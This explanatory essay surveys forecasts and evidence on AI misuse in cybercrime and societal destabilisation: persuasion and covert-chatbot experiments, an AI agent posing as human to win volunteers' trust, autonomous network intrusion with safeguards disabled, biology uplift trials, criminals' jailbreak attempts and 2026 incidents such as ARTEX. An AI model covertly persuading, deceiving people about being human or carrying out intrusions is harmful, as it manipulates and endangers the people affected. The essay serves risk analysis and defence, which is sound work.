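# Which uses of narrow AI could destabilise society, and what cybercrime looks like as jobs are automated

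## The 2019 question and what experts expected then

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs one task, or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, recognising faces or playing chess. Cybercrime is crime that people commit through or against computer systems. Researchers who study the risks of AI worry about the use of narrow AI in cybercrime. Software that does a single job cheaply and well could harm a society without having anything like general intelligence, and criminals could use it instead of paying people to do the same work.

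In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list of 30 questions. He thought the answers would help to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) safe, but that finding them would probably take expertise from other fields. In the third item, he asked through which tasks narrow AI is most likely to have "a destabilising impact on society", and what cybercrime might look like "when many important jobs have been automated". The item belongs to the first of four categories, on studying and understanding safety problems, which Ngo considered the most pressing.

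The neighbouring questions suggest why he asked about tasks. The list opens with the pressures towards general rather than narrow AI, and with the researcher Eric Drexler's idea that advanced capabilities might come from combining many narrow services. If Drexler was right, there would be no single powerful machine to examine, and researchers would have to look for dangers task by task. Developers also built systems for one task at a time then. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) describes this task-based approach as optimising a system for each job separately, much as engineers had to design each use of electricity. It contrasts this approach with systems that generalise, such as OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 had learned only to predict the next word of a text, but did well on other language tasks without special training.

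Generalising models have since become the usual kind. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still define narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task, in contrast to general-purpose AI, which can do many. They add that people often adapt general-purpose models to particular domains. A program that writes fraudulent emails in 2026 therefore probably uses a model that can also draft contracts and debug code. The term "narrow AI" remains useful only if it describes the one task the AI is performing, whatever else the underlying model can do. The same applies to agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

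Ngo did not define "destabilising", which could describe almost any large harm. A working definition is impairing institutions or essential services across a society, as opposed to causing many separate losses. If fraudsters take $500 from each of a million people, the losses total $500 million, but the banks keep operating normally. An attack that stops the banks from making payments for a week would put the society in serious trouble even if nothing were stolen. The distinction is less clear when separate losses accumulate until people stop trusting the telephone, the bank or the ballot, and several forecasts of the time concern such cases.

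### Whose jobs?

Ngo's sentence about cybercrime does not specify whose jobs the machines have taken. It allows three readings, and each calls for its own evidence.

AI may take over much of the work of cybercrime, such as writing the messages that deceive victims, searching software for flaws, negotiating ransoms and moving the money. Criminals already get some of this work done through cybercrime-as-a-service, a market in which they rent tools, access and labour from specialists. If an AI model can replace the specialists, the price falls and people with no skill of their own can buy these services. Testing this idea requires experiments on what AI can do and records of what criminals do with it.

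Alternatively, the crime comes from people who have lost legitimate work. An unemployed programmer or call-centre worker has both a motive and skills useful for fraud. Evidence for this would have to show that AI caused the job loss and that the job loss caused the crime.

The automated jobs could also become targets. When software approves invoices, answers customers or steers vehicles, a thief can fool the software instead of a person, and the same trick may work on every copy of it.

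### The forecast of cheaper attacks

A detailed forecast already existed when Ngo wrote. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and covered about five years ahead. Its examples include criminals who automate payment processing and dialogue with victims of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and attackers who corrupt the data that someone else's AI system learns from. Brundage, Avin and colleagues called threats from mass unemployment real and important but left them out as too indirect, so the forecast doesn't cover laid-off workers who turn to crime.

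Its central argument concerns a trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness, with phishing as the main example. In phishing, attackers pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. Ordinary phishers send identical messages to huge numbers of people and make money through volume, because nearly everyone ignores them. In spear phishing, the attacker picks a worthwhile target, studies that person's friends and colleagues, and writes a message that one of them might have sent. This works better, but each message takes skilled labour, so nobody could do it on a large scale.

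An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the amount stolen exceeds the cost. Suppose a tailored message costs $200 in labour and succeeds one time in ten. Only people who would lose more than $2,000 are then worth attacking. If automation cuts the cost to $1 and the success rate stays the same, the threshold drops to $10, and nearly everyone becomes worth sending a tailored message.

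Brundage and colleagues based this conclusion on two properties of AI systems. A trained system is often efficient, meaning it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, meaning it can do the task many more times with more computing power or more copies. Efficiency lets more people afford an attack, perhaps including people who do not speak the victim's language, and scalability lets existing attackers strike more often. Together, these properties make it worthwhile to attack victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

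The forecasters expected AI to make the trade-off less acute, not to remove it, a distinction that later retellings can miss. Defenders can automate as well, and the forecasters did not settle which side would gain in the long run. In one of their imagined scenarios, automated searches for software flaws first make big companies and parts of some Western governments safer. A year or two later, organised criminals adopt the technique and spread ransomware through old phones and household devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. The countermeasures then disable millions more devices, and heating and lighting systems fail in many places. These failures, some of them caused by the defenders, come closer to destabilising society than the ransoms do, because the ransoms are separate losses however many people pay them.

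All this rested on very little data. For *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), King, Aggarwal and colleagues searched five databases of academic literature in October 2017. Their case that such crime was feasible relied on two experiments. In one, researchers used machine learning to tailor phishing links to individual social media users. In the other, trading programs in a simulated market learned to place deceptive orders at a profit. The searches found nothing significant on nine areas of criminal law. These included public order, money laundering and offences against the government, which are all relevant to destabilisation. However, the search terms included the word "ethics", which must have excluded some technical work.

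### The London ranking

In February 2019, eight months before Ngo's list, University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the following 15 years. Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, ten from the public sector (police, defence and government) and seven from private companies. Most worked in Britain. The organisers published the results in August 2020. Their abstract gives 18 categories of crime, but the text describes 20.

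The delegates split into six groups and judged each crime on four dimensions:

- harm, to victims or to society;
- criminal profit, which covers any criminal aim, terror included;
- achievability, given the state of the technology and the practical obstacles;
- defeatability, where a high score, confusingly, means that the crime is hard to stop.

Each group had a grid for each dimension, with 16 squares in seven columns, one square high at the edges and four in the middle. The delegates wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved them around until the order looked right. The worst column had room for only one crime, so each group had to choose. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores, and rescaled each dimension so that its average score was zero.

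Six crimes ranked highest. Fake audio and video of real people came first, which gave UCL's press release its headline, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | high | high, though its lowest score | high | high |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | high | moderate | high | low |
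| Tailored phishing | just above average | high | high | high |
| Disruption of AI-controlled systems | high | high | lower | high |
| Large-scale blackmail | average | high | fairly low | high |
| AI-written fake news | above average | below average | above average | above average |

The disruption of AI-controlled systems is the entry that best fits the working definition of destabilising. Delegates imagined it causing power failures, gridlocked traffic and the breakdown of food supply. It is also the clearest case of automated jobs as targets. Impersonation is a borderline case. Much of it would be theft from individuals, but the delegates also feared that once convincing fakes circulate, anyone can dismiss as fake the genuine evidence that courts and governments depend on.

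To combine the four scores into one, the organisers used the formula

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit].

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how much damage it does. The smaller of the two determines the crime's score, so a crime must be both feasible and harmful to score high.

The formula matters for the ranking of one entry, "learning-based cyber attacks". Attacks at the time were either sophisticated and specific to one target, or crude and automated. The delegates considered AI that would probe many systems in parallel and attack each at its own weak point, which applies the earlier argument about scale and effectiveness to hacking instead of phishing. They thought such attacks would be harmful and profitable but doubted that anyone could carry them out, and the entry landed in the middle group. Invented scores show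 how much that doubt can affect the severity. A cyberattack with harm 0.8, profit 0.7, achievability −0.6 and defeatability 0.3 has a damage sum of 1.5 and a success sum of −0.3, so its severity is −0.3, below average. If achievability alone rises to 1.2, both sums are 1.5 and the severity is also 1.5.

Technical progress changes achievability more directly than the other three judgements, and over a 15-year horizon a low achievability score soon goes out of date. The delegates' doubt looks dated after the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. News also influenced the results. During the workshop, the press reported that OpenAI considered its new text generator, GPT-2, possibly too dangerous to release, and the organisers cited the story as evidence that AI-written fake news was highly achievable. They conceded that worries about elections and disinformation had shaped the rankings,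 and that they had no firm basis for weighting the four judgements against one another.

### Ngo's own attempt

Ngo returned to the subject in January 2021 with an essay, which he called very speculative, on risks that do not require AI systems to be autonomous agents with general capabilities. He examined manipulation most closely and gave reasons to think a narrow system could learn it: billions of people can provide feedback, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes so slowly that the data stay useful.

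He distinguished propaganda aimed at whole electorates from "mind-hacking" aimed at particular politicians. He was fairly optimistic about containing mind-hacking, because its most valuable victims would be powerful people who would act quickly against it, and protective software might become as common as spam filters. Propaganda worried him more, because it would be harder to suppress and could polarise a country enough to make a totalitarian takeover easier. AI could then help such a regime last, since a ruler who hands more of the work of control to machines needs fewer loyal people. He also discussed war between great powers, which AI might make more likely if it put nuclear retaliation in doubt or produced new weapons that changed the balance between attack and defence. The last danger to society on his list was the misuse of AI in general.

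The essay barely covers cybercrime, and Ngo expected ordinary mechanisms to cope with the failure of centralised services. His answer to the question in his first sentence is therefore mostly political, whereas the London delegates had started from crime. Deception and persuasion appear in both accounts and in the 2018 forecast, so they are the closest thing to a shared expectation from those years.

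### A ranking from 2025

A more recent survey had a larger panel and covered more than crime. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The main scenario ran to 2030 and assumed no additional safeguards.

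The five risks rated most severe on average were dangerous capabilities, competition among developers and states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information, all scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

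Cyberattacks seem to have risen from the middle of the London ranking to the top in 2025, but the comparison is weak because the 2025 category also includes biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons. The scores don't show how much of the 21% is for hacking. False information ranks near the top of both lists, which may mean that it is a lasting danger or only that people have kept worrying about it.

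A ranking like this is good evidence of what informed people fear, why they fear it and how far they agree, but it is a poor measure of how often something will happen. Differences of 0.05 on a five-point scale cannot establish an order, and the 95% interval around that 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Saeri and colleagues point out that some panellists nominated themselves, that each rated severity only in areas of personal expertise, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but one of them required 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel required one million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Many separate losses could meet that financial threshold without destabilising society.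 A little over a hundred million frauds of $1,000 each would exceed it, even if every bank and ministry kept working.

Unlike most of the 24 risks, cybercrime already happens, so an estimate of it can start from observed cases. The experts had no historical rate to start from for the centralisation of power or for AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended.

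## What controlled experiments show about persuasion, fraud, hacking and biology

The London delegates had very few experiments to go on when they ranked fake content above cyberattacks in 2019. Researchers have since tested AI on political persuasion, winning the trust of fraud victims, breaking into computer networks and laboratory work with viruses. A model can persuade, chat and hack by itself, through text and software. But a person has to carry out the laboratory work, and the benefit of AI there has been much harder to detect.

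### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants from an online panel. In three of the four, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject. A persuader's effect is how much more participants' opinions shifted than the control group's did.

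The human opponents were skilled persuaders. The 87 "selected laypeople" were the top performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

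| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching barely helped the debaters: after 43 of them had spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that beat them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and its checkable factual claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The AI's advantage therefore seems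 to come mostly from volume, which software can produce at little expense.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

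When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to covert influence. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are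 equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The true figure may be 0 rather than 1. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, chance alone would typically separate two of them by about 0.04 standard deviations, before adjusting for people's initial views. The 21 is the share of people giving a particular answer, so it should not be compared with Hackenburg's 12.9, which measures movement along a 100-point scale.

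Both of Velez's figures come from the same experiment, so differences in the kind of people studied cannot easily explain the gap. It probably arises because people in the open conversations were exposed to more persuasion. Those conversations are about the policy from the first line, and the persuader can make many claims. A covert chatbot has to wait for the user to raise the subject, which may seldom happen, and presumably cannot argue very hard without revealing its purpose.

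The eight-week experiment is a much better guide to a campaign that secretly slants a chatbot people already use. Hackenburg's design is closer to a campaign that uses false accounts to start political arguments with strangers, because in both the purpose is open and only the identity is hidden. But those strangers have to be willing to argue for a quarter of an hour without pay, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

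Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this so far. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no sign of them working on the public as they work on participants in studies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice. Even a one-point shift could decide a close referendum. But under the working definition, that would be destabilising only if it damaged the institution itself, for example by leading people to stop accepting the results of votes, and neither experiment measured such damage.

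### Romance-baiting

Persuasion in these experiments mostly meant giving people reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes this from manipulation, which deceives people so that they never get to inspect the reasons. Fraud is a form of manipulation, and the most detailed study of AI in fraud concerns romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds emotional trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

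*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from Southeast Asian scam compounds, conducted between 2022 and 2025, and with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so people still trapped in the compounds are probably underrepresented.

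The study's best-known figure is that 87% of scam labour is scripted conversation that AI could take over. The figure comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 260 of them followed playbooks to find targets and build trust by text, and about 40 managed the business, extracted the money and laundered it. Other compounds may divide the work differently, although insiders consistently said that low-level workers did the chatting and senior staff took over for the theft.

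All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Some scam compounds were trying out AI-written greetings and letting one worker run several chats at once. None of the insiders described a scam run entirely by AI. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model.

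Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could build trust as well as a person could. They enrolled 32 volunteers and analysed results from the 22 who did not withdraw. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, believing both to be human. One was an AI agent, and the other was a person from the university with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

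The volunteers trusted the AI more (p = 0.007). If they had trusted both partners equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a thousand. With the app, 46% (about ten people) complied with the AI's request and 18% (about four people) with the human's, but these numbers are too small to be decisive.

Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on those who complied with one but not the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard exact test gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different reason. Some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were also amateurs, and Gressel and colleagues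 expect that real scammers would do better.

The sample was small, but it supports the modest conclusion that an AI agent can pose as a person for a week and win at least as much trust as a lightly trained human. The trial cannot establish that AI is two and a half times as good at getting people to comply, and it did not test the final stage, when the victim hands over money. Popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because friendly, attentive chat looks harmless.

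The harm from romance-baiting is already large. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. These are still separate losses, however terrible for the victims, and using AI to make scammers' conversations cheaper would mainly cause more of them.

### Breaking into networks

Hacking can harm institutions more directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security.

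The hardest of them is Zero Energy, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports the results. Earlier ranges can resemble a puzzle with a built-in solution. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, its design went through a security review, and it has no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a weakness that the builders did not intend.

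OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes, in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. An earlier model tested for comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The test had no human comparison group, so it does not show how the models rank against professional hackers. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

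Twelve successes in 12 attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 78% or higher. That is impressive, but every attempt was on the same network design. The results show that the model is reliable on that design, but they are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could enter.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. No security team was watching for intruders or removing them. A real company may have defenders who notice strange activity within five hours, or it may have nobody watching. Many organisations are presumably less well protected than Zero Energy in every other respect.

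Even with these allowances, the result is a large change from April. The London delegates' main doubt about AI-driven attacks was whether anyone could carry them out, and a model has now got through a hardened network on its own for less than a day's skilled labour costs. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

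Most break-ins at single companies would cause separate losses rather than destabilise society. The test did not cover a lasting attack on an essential service or an attack on many organisations at once, although a low cost per attempt makes the second easier to imagine.

### Laboratory biology

An engineered virus would fit the working definition of destabilising better than any fraud, because an epidemic can close hospitals, schools and transport at the same time. The worry is that AI could give beginners skills that otherwise take years of training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in a real laboratory, using tasks that stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

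The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025 they worked alone, without instruction beyond safety training. All of them had the internet. Seventy-six had no AI, while the other 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous questions.

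Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.759). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

With only nine completions in all, the trial could not detect a moderate effect, so it does not prove that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. On the cell-growing task, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated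 that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the interval included no benefit.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. In hacking, models went from succeeding on a weakly defended network to succeeding on a hardened one in seven or eight months. Progress in practical biology may be slower, because better advice does not improve manual skill, but the trial is still a poor basis for reassurance about 2027. It also tested only beginners working alone. Trained biologists or organised groups could make fuller use of better advice.

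### From ability to use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the task, supplied the model and removed many of the obstacles. They measured what AI can do, but not who would use it, how much those users would profit or what defences they would face.

By the break-even reasoning behind the 2018 forecast, much depends on how often real defenders would stop an attack. If they stopped 99 of every 100 runs, then at Zero Energy's median cost of $168 per run, a successful break-in would cost about $16,800 in computing, less than many romance-baiting victims lose. If they stopped 9,999 of every 10,000, it would cost $1.68 million, and few targets would be worth attacking. The test doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

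Someone who wants to spread a disease may not care about profit at all, and so would weigh the costs and benefits differently. Scam compounds have less reason to adopt AI because forced labour is already cheap, so what works in a laboratory may not predict what criminals will use.

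## What records of real cybercrime show

Criminals discuss tools, prices and failures on open forums, while victims and government agencies report attacks. These two sources give different impressions of AI's effect on cybercrime. Forum discussions showed little change from AI by the middle of 2026, but that autumn agencies described a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### What criminals tell one another

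In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels for words connected with AI. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers read 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

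Hughes and colleagues treat cybercrime as a market of small start-ups that do almost no research and rely on other people's scripts, templates and services. They set out two scenarios for how AI might change this market. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (named after an anime series), AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang and are sold as software that the buyer leaves running for passive income. People would still have to maintain the software, and rival operators would compete for the same infected machines and customers.

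In the modest scenario, called "vibercrime", skilled criminals work somewhat faster, more beginners join in, and badly made products multiply, but the business models stay the same. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it.

Up to the end of 2025, beginners gained very little, less than in even the modest scenario. People who could already program saved time on routine code, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners did not know what to ask for or how to find mistakes in the code they got, and they could already download scripts that worked. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software vulnerability. Sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, but most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access. People claiming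 to be the developers of one much-publicised product admitted it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT.

AI did become established in bulk schemes with low profits, such as spam websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. These schemes already depended on automation because each page or account earns little. One common plan was to produce e-books with a chatbot, which might bring in a few hundred dollars a week but still took hours of copying and editing.

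Extra volume also damaged some of these markets. Spam sites lost visitors when Google began to answer searches with AI summaries, so their owners generated even more pages. Romance scammers complained that lonely people talked to chatbots instead, and that the remaining targets had grown suspicious. This qualifies the argument from cheaper attacks, which was based on a constant success rate. If many $1 messages make people so wary that one in 1,000 succeeds instead of one in ten, the break-even loss per victim rises from $10 to $1,000.

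The AI companies' safeguards seem to have helped too. By late 2024 forum members were struggling to find jailbreaks (ways to get a model to ignore its safety rules), and those they found usually stopped working within days. Determined criminals still got round the safeguards, but Hughes and colleagues argue that the added cost and trouble kept many schemes from growing.

They also argue that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. Experienced, well-equipped researchers can make an attack work even if it would not improve a criminal's business. Their example is Rowhammer, a sophisticated attack on memory chips that researchers know well and criminals hardly use. Programming is a small part of most cybercrime, which depends more on administration, customer service and moving money. The scam compounds' reliance on forced labour fits this pattern. The argument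 about laboratory demonstrations is weaker when someone turns a technique into free software, because criminals then no longer need the laboratory's skills or budget.

Hughes and colleagues cover 2026 separately, using a second sample that runs to 10 July. From January, forum members took up Anthropic's model Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. They still used it mainly for ordinary software, and the beginners still complained. Many announced a finished AI-assisted project, then found they could not make money from it. Members also began using agents, but mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. Some swindled others by selling fake access to Claude. Up to mid-2026, the researchers found no evidence of major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime.

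### Fraud on the Dread forum

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, examined fraud in more detail. They collected 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the anonymous Tor network. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud: technical capability, stolen data, techniques, false identities, execution against banks, and extraction of the money. Then they searched for 32 AI-related terms, including the names of popular models.

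Only 1,102 posts and comments matched, and 682 of them came from the hacking community. The execution stage had three matches and the extraction stage five. The communities for these two stages are small, but their size does not explain the low counts. At the average rate of the other non-hacking communities, their 17,698 posts and comments would have included about 25 matches instead of eight.

The search measured talk about AI, which can differ a good deal from use. A fraudster who writes messages with ChatGPT has no need to mention it, while someone who comments on a news story about deepfakes adds to the total. Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI is of little use at the later stages, whether it has yet to reach them, or whether operators avoid discussing it in semi-public forums.

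Some evidence suggests that fraudsters use AI more than they discuss it. According to figures that Sundriyal and colleagues cite, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Victims may misjudge whether a fraudster used AI, so the total could be too high or too low. But the scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards all reported using ChatGPT daily. Such workers can learn from their managers and colleagues, so they have little reason to ask for help on the forum Dread.

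### What victims and agencies reported

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) described a group, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, that had used Claude against about 30 organisations and left most of the work to the model. Anthropic said that only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Hughes and colleagues point out that the group used AI to run ordinary, freely available hacking tools on a larger scale, not to invent new methods. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the journalist Dan Goodin reported that critics also doubted how much the automation had achieved, given the high failure rate.

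A high failure rate matters less when attempts take little effort, so the critics could be right about this campaign and still underestimate the method. The case also involved spying, apparently for a government, so it is weak evidence about criminals who have to make a profit.

The reports became more serious in autumn 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) said that organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using AI agents originally designed to test defences. The phrase "marked rise" doesn't specify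 how many attacks there were or what level they rose from.

ARTEX drew more attention than any other tool. The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) says that a developer released it in July 2026, describing it as a tool for authorised security testing, and that attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate. The FBI warned that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, and that some intruders had gone from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

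One of the alert's most alarming figures is uncertain. The 13 November version describes an attack on customers of a cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further client accounts. The text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, refers only to attempted sign-ins. If the later wording is right, the attackers tried more than 2,250 accounts but could have entered far fewer.

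The European Commission, the EU's executive body, detected an attack on 22 October. It reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign", and Politico reported that the EU's computer emergency team had identified ARTEX. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the Commission also took several services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

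On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned of worldwide campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The notice uses "Super Intelligence" for what other agencies call AI, so the term does not imply that the attackers had systems more capable than people.

### Why the records disagree

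Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. The Dread data end in January 2026 and the larger forum study's data end on 10 July, both before the first known misuse of ARTEX in August, so neither study can contradict the reports from the autumn.

Hughes and colleagues anticipated part of what happened. They expected criminals to adapt tools from legitimate industry instead of inventing their own, and ARTEX began as a tool for security testers. They also reasoned that if AI were transforming cybercrime, a secondary market in tools, adaptations and services would have appeared on the forums, but they didn't find one. The FBI has since described community versions of ARTEX, a paid edition and more than 1,600 installations visible on the internet. Some of the installations may belong to legitimate testers, but this looks like the beginning of such a market.

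The disagreement about beginners is harder to resolve. Forum members said that AI was useful mainly to skilled people, whereas the FBI says that ARTEX makes complex attacks possible for people with hardly any skill. Both could be true, since ARTEX may demand less of its users than a coding assistant does. But the FBI's statement is about what the tool makes possible, so it doesn't show that beginners carried out the autumn attacks. To show that, investigators would have to identify the attackers and find out how skilled they were before they used the tool.

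The records also cover different people. Anyone can join the forums in the Hughes study, and the researchers acknowledge that their data leave out professional groups and invitation-only circles. Skilled criminals who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret. The researchers reply that earlier innovations still led to guides and services for sale. That is a reasonable argument about techniques that spread widely, but the forum data would not reveal a few capable groups working in private.

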